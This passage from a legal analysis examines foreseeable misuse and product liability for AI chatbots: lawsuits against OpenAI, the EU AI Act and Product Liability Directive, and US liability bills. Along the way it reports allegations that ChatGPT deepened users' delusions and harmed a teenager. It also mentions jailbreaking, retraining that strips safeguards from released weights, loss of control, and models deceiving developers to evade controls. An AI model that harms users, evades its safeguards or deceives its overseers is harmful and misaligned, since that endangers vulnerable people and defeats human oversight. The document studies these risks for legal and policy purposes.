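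In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause of the death, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to Futurism. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or from bypassing its safety measures.

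Defence lawyers usually plead everything that might apply, so this list should not be read as a worked-out theory. Of the five descriptions, "unforeseeable" matters most in California, because only unforeseeable misuse defeats a claim there, and OpenAI would have the burden of proving it. The others carry less weight. The state's supreme court rejected *intended* use as the limit of a maker's responsibility in *Barker*. Whether a use was authorised depends on the company's rules, and "improper" adds little to "misuse".

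The argument that Adam's use was unforeseeable looks difficult to make. A company that builds a system to flag talk of suicide expects some users to talk about suicide. The terms of use also suggest that OpenAI foresaw this, since there is little reason to forbid something nobody could foresee. GM had a similar problem when it blamed owners for overloading trucks after its own lawyer had written that everybody knew owners did this. If OpenAI's staff knew before the launch that vulnerable people would come to depend on the model, as the family alleges, the company's argument is close to hopeless.

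OpenAI could lose on foreseeability and still win the case, because the family also has to show that the design was defective and contributed to Adam's death. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he started using it. The first claim is about whether the safeguards were adequate, but a message that appears 100 times without changing anything is weak evidence that a safeguard works. In the Autopilot cases, Joshua Brown had responded to every alert and still wasn't watching the road. The second claim is about causation, which may be the hardest issue for both sides because suicide rarely has a single cause.

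*Raine* also differs from the Autopilot crashes. Tesla's steering sensor often registered inattentive drivers as attentive, whereas the monitoring in *Raine* allegedly detected the danger repeatedly. Failing to act on a correct warning is harder to defend than failing to detect the danger. The closer comparison is with George McGee, whose 23 strikeouts Tesla recorded and did little about.

*Raine* is now one of a large group of cases. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI before a single judge in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental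 illness, whose family says that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. A misuse defence would be hard to make in his case, because discussing philosophy is a very ordinary use of a chatbot. OpenAI might instead argue that nobody could have predicted where such a conversation would lead.

### Whether a ban in the terms of use is enough

OpenAI has a reasonable case for relying on its terms. ChatGPT can do so many things that the company cannot make it equally safe for all of them, and the company must be able to prohibit some uses. Deliberately talking the model out of its safeguards is also more serious than ignoring a contract term. Parents have some responsibility for what their children use, and a term requiring their consent gives them a role.

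But a term of use is a promise the user makes, often without reading it, and it does not describe what might go wrong. Like Tesla's on-screen messages in *Benavides*, a clause that forbids using a chatbot for self-harm is closer to an instruction than to a warning. A parent would not learn from it that a teenager may grow dependent on the software, or that its safeguards may fail. Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using Character.AI if she had known of its dangers, and Conway thought this was enough for a warning claim. Character Technologies had wanted her to show that she habitually read warnings or restricted his devices, but Conway knew of no authority that required it.

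Even a good warning would not settle the design claim if a safer design was reasonably available. A ban that the software does not enforce is what the NTSB would call a soft constraint. If a company forbids minors to use its product without consent but does not check anyone's age, the ban mainly helps the company defend itself after something has gone wrong.

The terms of use can even help the plaintiff. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) points to a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life is trying to recover what it spent responding to meritless, AI-assisted court filings. The law firm expects lawyers to use terms and disclosures as evidence of when a company recognised a risk. Using prohibitions this way could discourage companies from writing clear rules, so courts would do well to treat a ban as evidence that the company foresaw a problem, not as an admission that its product was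 defective.

### People who never used the chatbot

Stein-Erik Soelberg, who lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours and came to believe that she was trying to kill him. He killed her and then himself. In December 2025 the bank handling her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court. The bank's lawyers wrote that she "never used ChatGPT" and could not protect herself from a danger she could not see (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Later that month the administrator of Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit that treats him as a victim too.

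The defences based on the user's conduct are much weaker against Adams's estate. She had not agreed to any terms of use and could not have seen a warning on the screen. She had not misused anything, so the award can't be reduced for her own fault, as was also true of Naibel Benavides Leon. Product law has long protected bystanders. Conway's order in *Garcia* cites a 1976 decision in which Florida's supreme court extended strict liability to cover injuries to foreseeable bystanders.

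Causation becomes harder to prove, though, because courts often hold that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's mistake and the injury, unless the crime was a foreseeable result of the mistake. The estate would have to show both that a chatbot that agrees with everything can deepen a user's delusions and that OpenAI should have foreseen violence against other people.

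Judge Richard Seeborg relied on this difference in April 2026, when he refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case in favour of the state one. The two estates make the same legal claims about the same conversations. But according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. A company might also know about one of these risks and not the other, which would affect its duty to warn. A jury could therefore hold OpenAI responsible for only one of the deaths.

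Duty is the main issue in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replied in September 2026 that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and filed what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first lawsuit by a state against the company.

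OpenAI's argument is a good answer to the claim that it should have alerted someone about this particular man. It is a weaker answer to a claim about design, which does not require the maker to have known what any one customer intended. The widow would still have to name a safeguard that would have made a difference, which could be hard if the gunman asked only for information he could easily have found elsewhere.

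A company's position changes once someone tells it about a specific user. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day and, in her emergency *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), asked the court to keep him off all OpenAI products and to make the company check that he had not opened new accounts. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on 13 April to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

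Doe asked for something closer to the week-long suspension in Tesla's recall remedy than to the damages in *Benavides*. Cutting off one known user takes little effort and does not make the chatbot worse for anyone else. But it depends on the victim finding out in time and on the company being able to recognise the same man under another name.

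## Foreseeable misuse in European AI and product law

American courts are deciding case by case how far product law covers chatbots. The European Union has instead passed two laws that expressly cover AI. The AI Act, which regulators enforce, puts duties on companies before and after a system goes on sale. The new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to compensation. Both laws depend on what a company could reasonably foresee, but they word this differently, which affects how each treats misuse.

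### Two definitions

The heaviest duties in the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), concern *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. These duties largely do not apply to cars because the EU has separate approval rules for vehicles.

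The Act calls a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the *provider*. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page in the online guide to the Act run by the EU's executive, gives the two definitions on which the high-risk duties depend:

- *Intended purpose* is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The evidence for it includes the instructions and technical documentation, but also "promotional or sales materials and statements".
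- *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that could come about through "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or because the system interacts with another one, which may itself be an AI system.

The reference to sales materials stops a provider from stating a narrow purpose in the manual while advertising a broader one. Under this definition, GM's 1965 brochure showing a pickup with a camper would probably have made carrying a camper part of the truck's intended purpose.

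The definition of misuse doesn't depend on whether the user was careless. Recital 65, one of the Act's non-binding explanatory passages, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", which is close to Leventhal's idea of ordinary abuse. The definition's reference to other AI systems goes further than anything in *Wheels*. If one company's AI agent predictably sends work to another company's system, the second company may have to plan for that use, even though no person chose it.

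### A hiring tool used for the wrong job

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applications for warehouse jobs. The company has tested it only on warehouse applicants and says so in the instructions. A hospital buys it to hire storeroom staff, and then a busy recruiter uses it to shortlist nurses. The software marks people down for long gaps in employment. Many of the nurses with gaps are women returning to work after having children, so the shortlist leaves out good candidates and discriminates against women.

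Ranking nurses is outside the intended purpose, but the vendor should expect an employer that owns a hiring tool to try it on other vacancies. Article 9 therefore requires the vendor to evaluate the risks of such misuse as part of risk management throughout the system's life.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act has a gap in its wording on foreseeable misuse. Point (a) requires providers to identify risks that arise in intended use, and point (b) requires them to evaluate risks in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. But point (d) requires measures only against the risks from point (a). Read literally, providers must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse but need not address them. That reading is probably wrong, because a later paragraph tells providers to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all these points, as far as is technically feasible. Under Recital 65, providers should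 also mitigate risks in light of foreseeable misuse. Still, a company facing a fine could cite the wording of point (d) in its defense.

Article 9 puts design first, then other controls, then information and training, much like the American preference for designing out a hazard instead of warning about it. If the vendor could do so at low cost, it should make the software refuse to rank applicants for jobs it has not been tested for, or at least flag those jobs. Either measure would be a usage control, like confining a driver-assist system to mapped highways.

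The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for calibrating the Act's main requirements. Providers need such criteria because two competent engineers could read Article 9 and disagree about whether an on-screen warning is enough.

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The vendor would have to explain that rankings may be unfair in occupations where career breaks are common, so "For warehouse jobs only" would not be enough. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom similarly distinguished between telling drivers to hold the wheel and telling them what might happen if they did not.

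Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, partly to limit the remaining risk from misuse. The recruiter must be able to understand the software's limits, override a ranking, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is the Act's closest equivalent to driver monitoring, but it is weaker because the vendor has to make oversight possible, and nothing in Article 14 clearly requires it to check that anyone is overseeing. A recruiter could approve every shortlist within two seconds, much as Joshua Brown touched the wheel after each alert.

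The hospital also has duties, including following the instructions, so it could break the law through the same misuse that the vendor should have foreseen. Unlike the Miami jury, a regulator can pursue both the hospital and the vendor without having to divide the fault between them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools. For systems embedded in products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

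### Models without an intended purpose

The vendor in this example can start from a list of jobs on which it tested its software, but the developer of a large language model has no such list. Its engineers also cannot work out what to test from the model's stated purpose. If that purpose is "any lawful task", hardly anything short of a crime counts as misuse, and if it is narrow, most of what people do with the model does.

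The first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models. The EU added them after generative AI spread rapidly, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the law. Under the final text, developers must document a model's intended tasks and acceptable-use policy, and give information to companies that build on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The documentation requirement does not create a duty to manage foreseeable misuse.

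For the most capable models, Articles 51 to 55 instead use *systemic risk*, which is a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on those models.

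In this definition, "reasonably foreseeable" describes the harm, whereas in the definition of misuse it describes the user's behaviour. A developer therefore has to ask what damage its model's ability to write malware could do, without having to decide whether someone who uses the model to write malware is departing from its purpose. This definition covers both deliberate attackers and careless users.

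The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model should not count. The Commission can also designate a model itself. Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
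- Assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

This approach is weak on harm to individuals. One teenager's dependence on a chatbot does not have a significant impact on the EU market, however foreseeable it was. A death like Adam Raine's could still be a *serious incident*, which the Act defines to include events that "directly or indirectly" lead to someone's death. The developer might then have to report the death without having had any duty under Article 55 to prevent it. A regulator could answer that dependence among thousands of teenagers is a risk to public health and so can be systemic. That argument is reasonable but would need evidence of a pattern, whereas the high-risk rules apply to the vendor of a hiring tool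 without such evidence.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is only a few lines long. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk. The process goes roughly as follows:

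1. The developer lists risks that its model could pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, rights and society.
2. It writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm, and tests the model. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
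3. It compares the result with limits it has set in advance, allowing for uncertainty and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
4. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and keeps watching for new evidence after release.

The first step includes malicious use. Under the code, a developer cannot dismiss a bioweapons scenario on the ground that the user would be a criminal, because the scenario is meant to address criminal use. In *Wheels*, by contrast, GM could have defeated the defect claim by proving that gross abuse had broken the wheels.

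A developer's first report of a serious incident is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could reward a company for not finding out, much as NHTSA's crash-reporting order can. To limit this problem, the code has developers check sources such as news reports and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them.

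In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first complaint is hard to accept in full, since without the code a developer would have only the phrase "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" to work from. The second is stronger, because the code turns that phrase into a long list of procedures. But Meta can comply with Article 55 in another way if it shows the Commission that its way is adequate.

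An opposite objection is that developers set their own limits for acceptable risk. NHTSA made a similar mistake in 2017, when it gave Tesla credit for considering inattentive drivers without finding out whether the safeguards worked. The code is better in one respect, because developers have to test whether their safeguards work. But a company with a lenient but well-documented limit may look much the same on paper as one with a strict limit, unless the AI Office is willing to dispute the limit itself.

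The duties on model developers began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026, so any record of enforcement is at most four months old. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

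### When a customer changes the purpose

The high-risk rules can still apply to a general-purpose system once someone gives it a specific purpose. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over a provider's duties.

*How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. If Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids filtering job applications and someone at another company uses Copilot to screen CVs anyway, that company could become the provider of a high-risk hiring system. It would then have to provide the risk management, instructions and oversight required by Articles 9, 13 and 14, for software it did not build and cannot inspect. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers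 without realising it.

A reasonable reply is that the employer chose to use the software for hiring, knows which jobs it is filling, and can stop using it for that. Microsoft could not test its assistant for every use that the Act lists as high-risk. The original provider also usually has to give the new provider information and technical help.

However, the developer does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can therefore move most of the work to the customer, and withhold the help the customer would need, by adding a sentence to its terms. In *Wheels*, a limit in the manual did not excuse GM if owners commonly exceeded it. Screening CVs with an AI office assistant is surely as foreseeable as overloading a pickup, and the developer may be able to block it or display a warning at little cost.

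The definition of intended purpose gives some protection here. If the developer's salespeople promote the assistant for recruitment, a ban in the small print should do little to exclude that use from its intended purpose. It is less clear what happens when one employee breaks the employer's own rules by using the assistant to screen CVs. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems around the time of the Omnibus. The question will not have practical consequences until December 2027.

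### Compensation under the new directive

The AI Act does not give an injured person a claim for damages. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. It counts software as a product, which settles for Europe the question Judge Conway had to work out in *Garcia*. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

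A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This test is closer to the American consumer expectations test than to risk-utility, and the claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its "reasonably foreseeable use", any ability it has to keep learning, and the needs of its intended users.

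The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to foreseeable "use and misuse". The final article in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) drops "misuse", but the recitals largely restore it by counting misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances" as foreseeable use. Their examples are a machine operator whose concentration lapses and the predictable behaviour of children. The San Antonio driver who kept glancing at his screen fits the first example well, and a lonely 14-year-old on a companion app fits the second.

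The word "unreasonable" makes this narrower than American law, where unreasonable conduct excuses the maker only if it was also unforeseeable. Under the European recital, a company could argue that planning a murder with a chatbot is an unreasonable misuse, which a court should ignore even if the company foresaw it. No court has decided the point, and the victim's family could answer that the list of circumstances is open-ended and that the public is entitled to expect some protection against dangerous users.

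The recitals also state that information is not a product, which could revive the American dispute about content and design. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed a newspaper's health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could compare a dangerous medication schedule to that column. The better view is probably that the product is the software that generates the schedule, which has no counterpart in a newspaper, but the directive does not state this.

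The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover the loss of a job, so a nurse whom the hiring software unfairly rejected would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination. A separate proposed directive on AI liability might have made some such claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025, as Law360 reports.

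### Proof, updates and other people's fault

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

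*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by Reed Smith, a law firm that advises companies, describes the presumptions as friendly to claimants. They are, but they also compensate for the developer's control of most of the evidence about a model.

A product is also presumed defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Articles 9, 13 and 14 of the AI Act may qualify as such requirements once they apply. Whether Article 55 qualifies is less clear, because it is meant to prevent large-scale harm and the claimant is one person.

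A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence is not available if the defect was caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, control includes the ability to supply updates. A chatbot company that runs its model on its own servers keeps that control for as long as it offers the service. If reports show that users are being harmed in a way nobody had predicted, the company cannot rely on how safe the model seemed at launch. The position is less clear for a model that people download and run themselves, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

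A company that builds a product around someone else's model is liable for defects in that model. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the product defective. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or the product maker's instructions. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to settle their shares.

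Unlike Florida law, the directive also does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim when a defect and another person's conduct together cause the damage. On the Miami jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.57 million, and would have had to try to recover George McGee's share from him. It would not have owed the other $200 million, because the directive does not provide for punitive damages. The victim's own fault can still reduce the award or defeat the claim. Manufacturers cannot limit or exclude their liability by contract, so OpenAI could not use its terms of use to limit what it owes a European user, though it could still argue that a user who broke those terms was at fault.

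### How many countries are ready

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December. The EU corrected that date in May 2026 because the original text had missed a day. The rule is hard to apply to a chatbot that has been on sale for years and changes every month, and companies will probably dispute whether a particular update amounts to a new product.

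About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since published its law, on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). That makes at least four of 27 countries, and possibly more, since the Netherlands and Slovakia were also aiming for the autumn. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

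The delay matters because an EU directive does not, by itself, impose duties on private companies. A person injured in a country that has not yet implemented the directive would have to sue under the old national law, and the courts would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible. Even the countries that implement it on time will differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, whereas Germany generally will not. Finland and Sweden have also proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", so claimants there may find it easier to get a presumption of defect.

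## American proposals to treat AI models as products

The European directive counts software as a product, but no federal statute in the United States does. Two recent proposals would change American law on this point. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue in federal court over harm from any AI system. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, offers state legislatures the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template bill covering the most capable AI models.

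Neither bill is law. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026. The institute's bill has no force unless a state adopts it.

Suppose a company publishes a language model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. Someone retrains the model until it stops refusing criminal requests, then rents it out. A fraudster uses it to impersonate a bank and empties a pensioner's account. The two bills set similar but not identical rules for when the company can blame the people who later modified or used the model.

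### Who counts as the maker

Under the AI LEAD Act, a *developer* is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A *deployer* is anyone who uses or operates one, even for personal purposes. A deployer becomes liable as a developer if they substantially modify the system, or if they cause the harm by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. The fraudster and the person who removed the safeguards could therefore both be liable, but that alone does not release the company.

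The bill's definition of deployer is wide enough to include a teenager using a chatbot at home. A company might argue that a user who broke its terms had intentionally misused the system and should bear part of the blame. The bill does not clearly settle whether that argument would succeed. It voids terms that waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability, so a company could cite its terms as evidence of the intended use but not to avoid liability.

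The institute's bill treats the "frontier AI developer" as the manufacturer. This is a company that has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation (provisionally 10²⁶ operations, with each state to settle the figure), or that develops or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death or comparable harm if it operated without meaningful human control. If one company builds on another's base model, each developer that meets the definition is a manufacturer.

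The Future of Life Institute's reason is that developers alone control the design, training data and test results. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the institute's July summary of its bill, argues that those best placed to prevent harm now face the least accountability. The bill would also void any contract in which a customer promises to cover the developer's liability. This would stop a model company from passing the cost of the pensioner's claim to a small firm that had no way to test the model.

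### When misuse relieves the developer

| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Any AI system | Frontier models |
| Test of defect | Mostly reasonable care, with one strict-liability ground | The state's existing tests, plus listed factors |
| Foreseeable misuse | Counts in judging whether a product is unreasonably dangerous | Courts consider how well the developer guarded against it |
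| Altered models | No strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification | Developer must prove that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |
| Autonomous behaviour | "Design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours | Not a defence |

The AI LEAD Act gives a claimant four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last mentions misuse. It covers a product that is dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and the developer is liable even if it took every possible care. California has had a similar rule since *Barker*.

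For design claims, the bill adopts the Restatement's requirement of a reasonable alternative design, with an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". The scope of this requirement is unclear because the clause refers back to the ground of careless design but not to strict liability. A claimant who relies on strict liability could argue that no alternative design is necessary. Developers would surely reply that Congress could not have meant the requirement to be so easy to avoid.

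The institute's bill makes foreseeable misuse one of many factors a court must consider when deciding whether a model is defective. The court looks at whether the developer identified and reduced the risk of misuse before release, and whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against *jailbreaking* (using prompts to get around a model's restrictions) and against retraining that removes the safeguards. A control that is impractical in real conditions does not rule out a defect. The NTSB made much the same criticism of Autopilot's steering-wheel alerts after the Williston crash.

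A developer could still raise a misuse defence under the bill, which keeps each state's existing product law. It could argue that a particular misuse was unforeseeable or that the user's crime was the real cause of the harm. Following good industry practice helps the developer, but does not protect it if the model fell short on control, safeguards or testing. The developer must keep its test results and incident records for six years. If it cannot produce them, the court may assume they would have helped the claimant.

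Both bills have an exception for altered models, and the company in the fraud example would probably rely on it. Under the AI LEAD Act, a *substantial modification* is a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The institute's version does not cover routine retraining or any modification the developer should have known its release would enable.

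Neither exception would help developers much. Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can strip out a model's safeguards. A developer that publishes weights can hardly call this unexpected. The exceptions would be more useful if a customer had added a dangerous new ability that nobody could have predicted from the original model. The institute's bill would require the developer to prove this, while the Senate bill does not assign the burden of proof.

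The pensioner would still have to prove a defect. A lawyer might argue that the developer should have released the model only through a monitored online service, or left some material out of its training. Neither argument is easy to make when the skill is as ordinary as writing a convincing letter. The AI LEAD Act expressly covers purely financial losses like this one, but ordinary state product law often does not.

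The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) resembles the Senate bill, but a deployer's intentional misuse counts only if it contradicts the developer's express warranty. If a developer made few express warranties, fewer uses would therefore count as misuse. Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

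The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a stricter bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and classify their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, a category that tort law traditionally applies to activities such as blasting. Under this kind of strict liability, a claimant does not need to show that the developer was careless or the model defective.

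A different Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit developers' liability for critical harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons such as biological ones. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore escape liability for helping someone make a weapon. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026.

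### State laws and the threat of federal override

Recent state laws on chatbots are narrower than any of these proposals. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law banning companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From January 2027, the state attorney general can sue violators for damages or ask a court to shut their chatbots down. In September, California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Its new laws also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

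When a legislature bans a named feature, prosecutors do not have to argue about misuse or show that a child's dependence was foreseeable, because the legislature has already decided that the feature is too dangerous. But like a performance standard for cars, a list of banned features does not cover dangers that legislators did not know about when they wrote it.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, also bars defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. It covers AI of every kind. The law does not mention misuse by the user, so a developer can still raise that as a defence.

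Congress could override some of this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). It would suspend state rules on the development of AI models for three years. But it would spare common-law remedies, laws of general applicability, and laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to a summary quoted in The Hill's *House drops 300-page AI framework draft* (2026).

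Lawsuits like *Garcia* should therefore survive under the House draft. If a state adopted the institute's bill, that law would be less certain to survive. Opponents could call it a rule about model development, since it applies only to frontier models and makes testing before release relevant to liability. The state could answer that it only clarifies who can sue under existing product law. The AI LEAD Act would avoid this dispute because it overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states give stronger protection.

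In September, Senate negotiators discussed a broader approach. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the talks concerned making companies responsible for designing safe AI products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If the final duty covered only *known* major risks, as the first headline suggests, it would be narrower than a duty to plan for foreseeable misuse, because a developer could meet it without considering misuse that had not yet happened.

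### Reporting without a finding of defect

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act instead require frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but neither provides a way to find a model defective. This omission is partly a reaction to the defeat of SB 1047, a stronger bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the transparency bills that followed departed from SB 1047's provisions on developer liability. Similar bills have since appeared in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

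As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

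Under California's list, a fraudster who robbed one pensioner would not trigger a report. A death like Adam Raine's probably would not either, because the chatbot was under its developer's control and only one person died. NHTSA learned about drivers' inattention from hundreds of crashes that each hurt a few people. California's list would not produce a similar record of everyday misuse, although it might give early warning of something much worse.

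The penalties are also modest for companies of this size. State frameworks cap a developer's total liability for incidents at $1 million to $3 million, while the House draft would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

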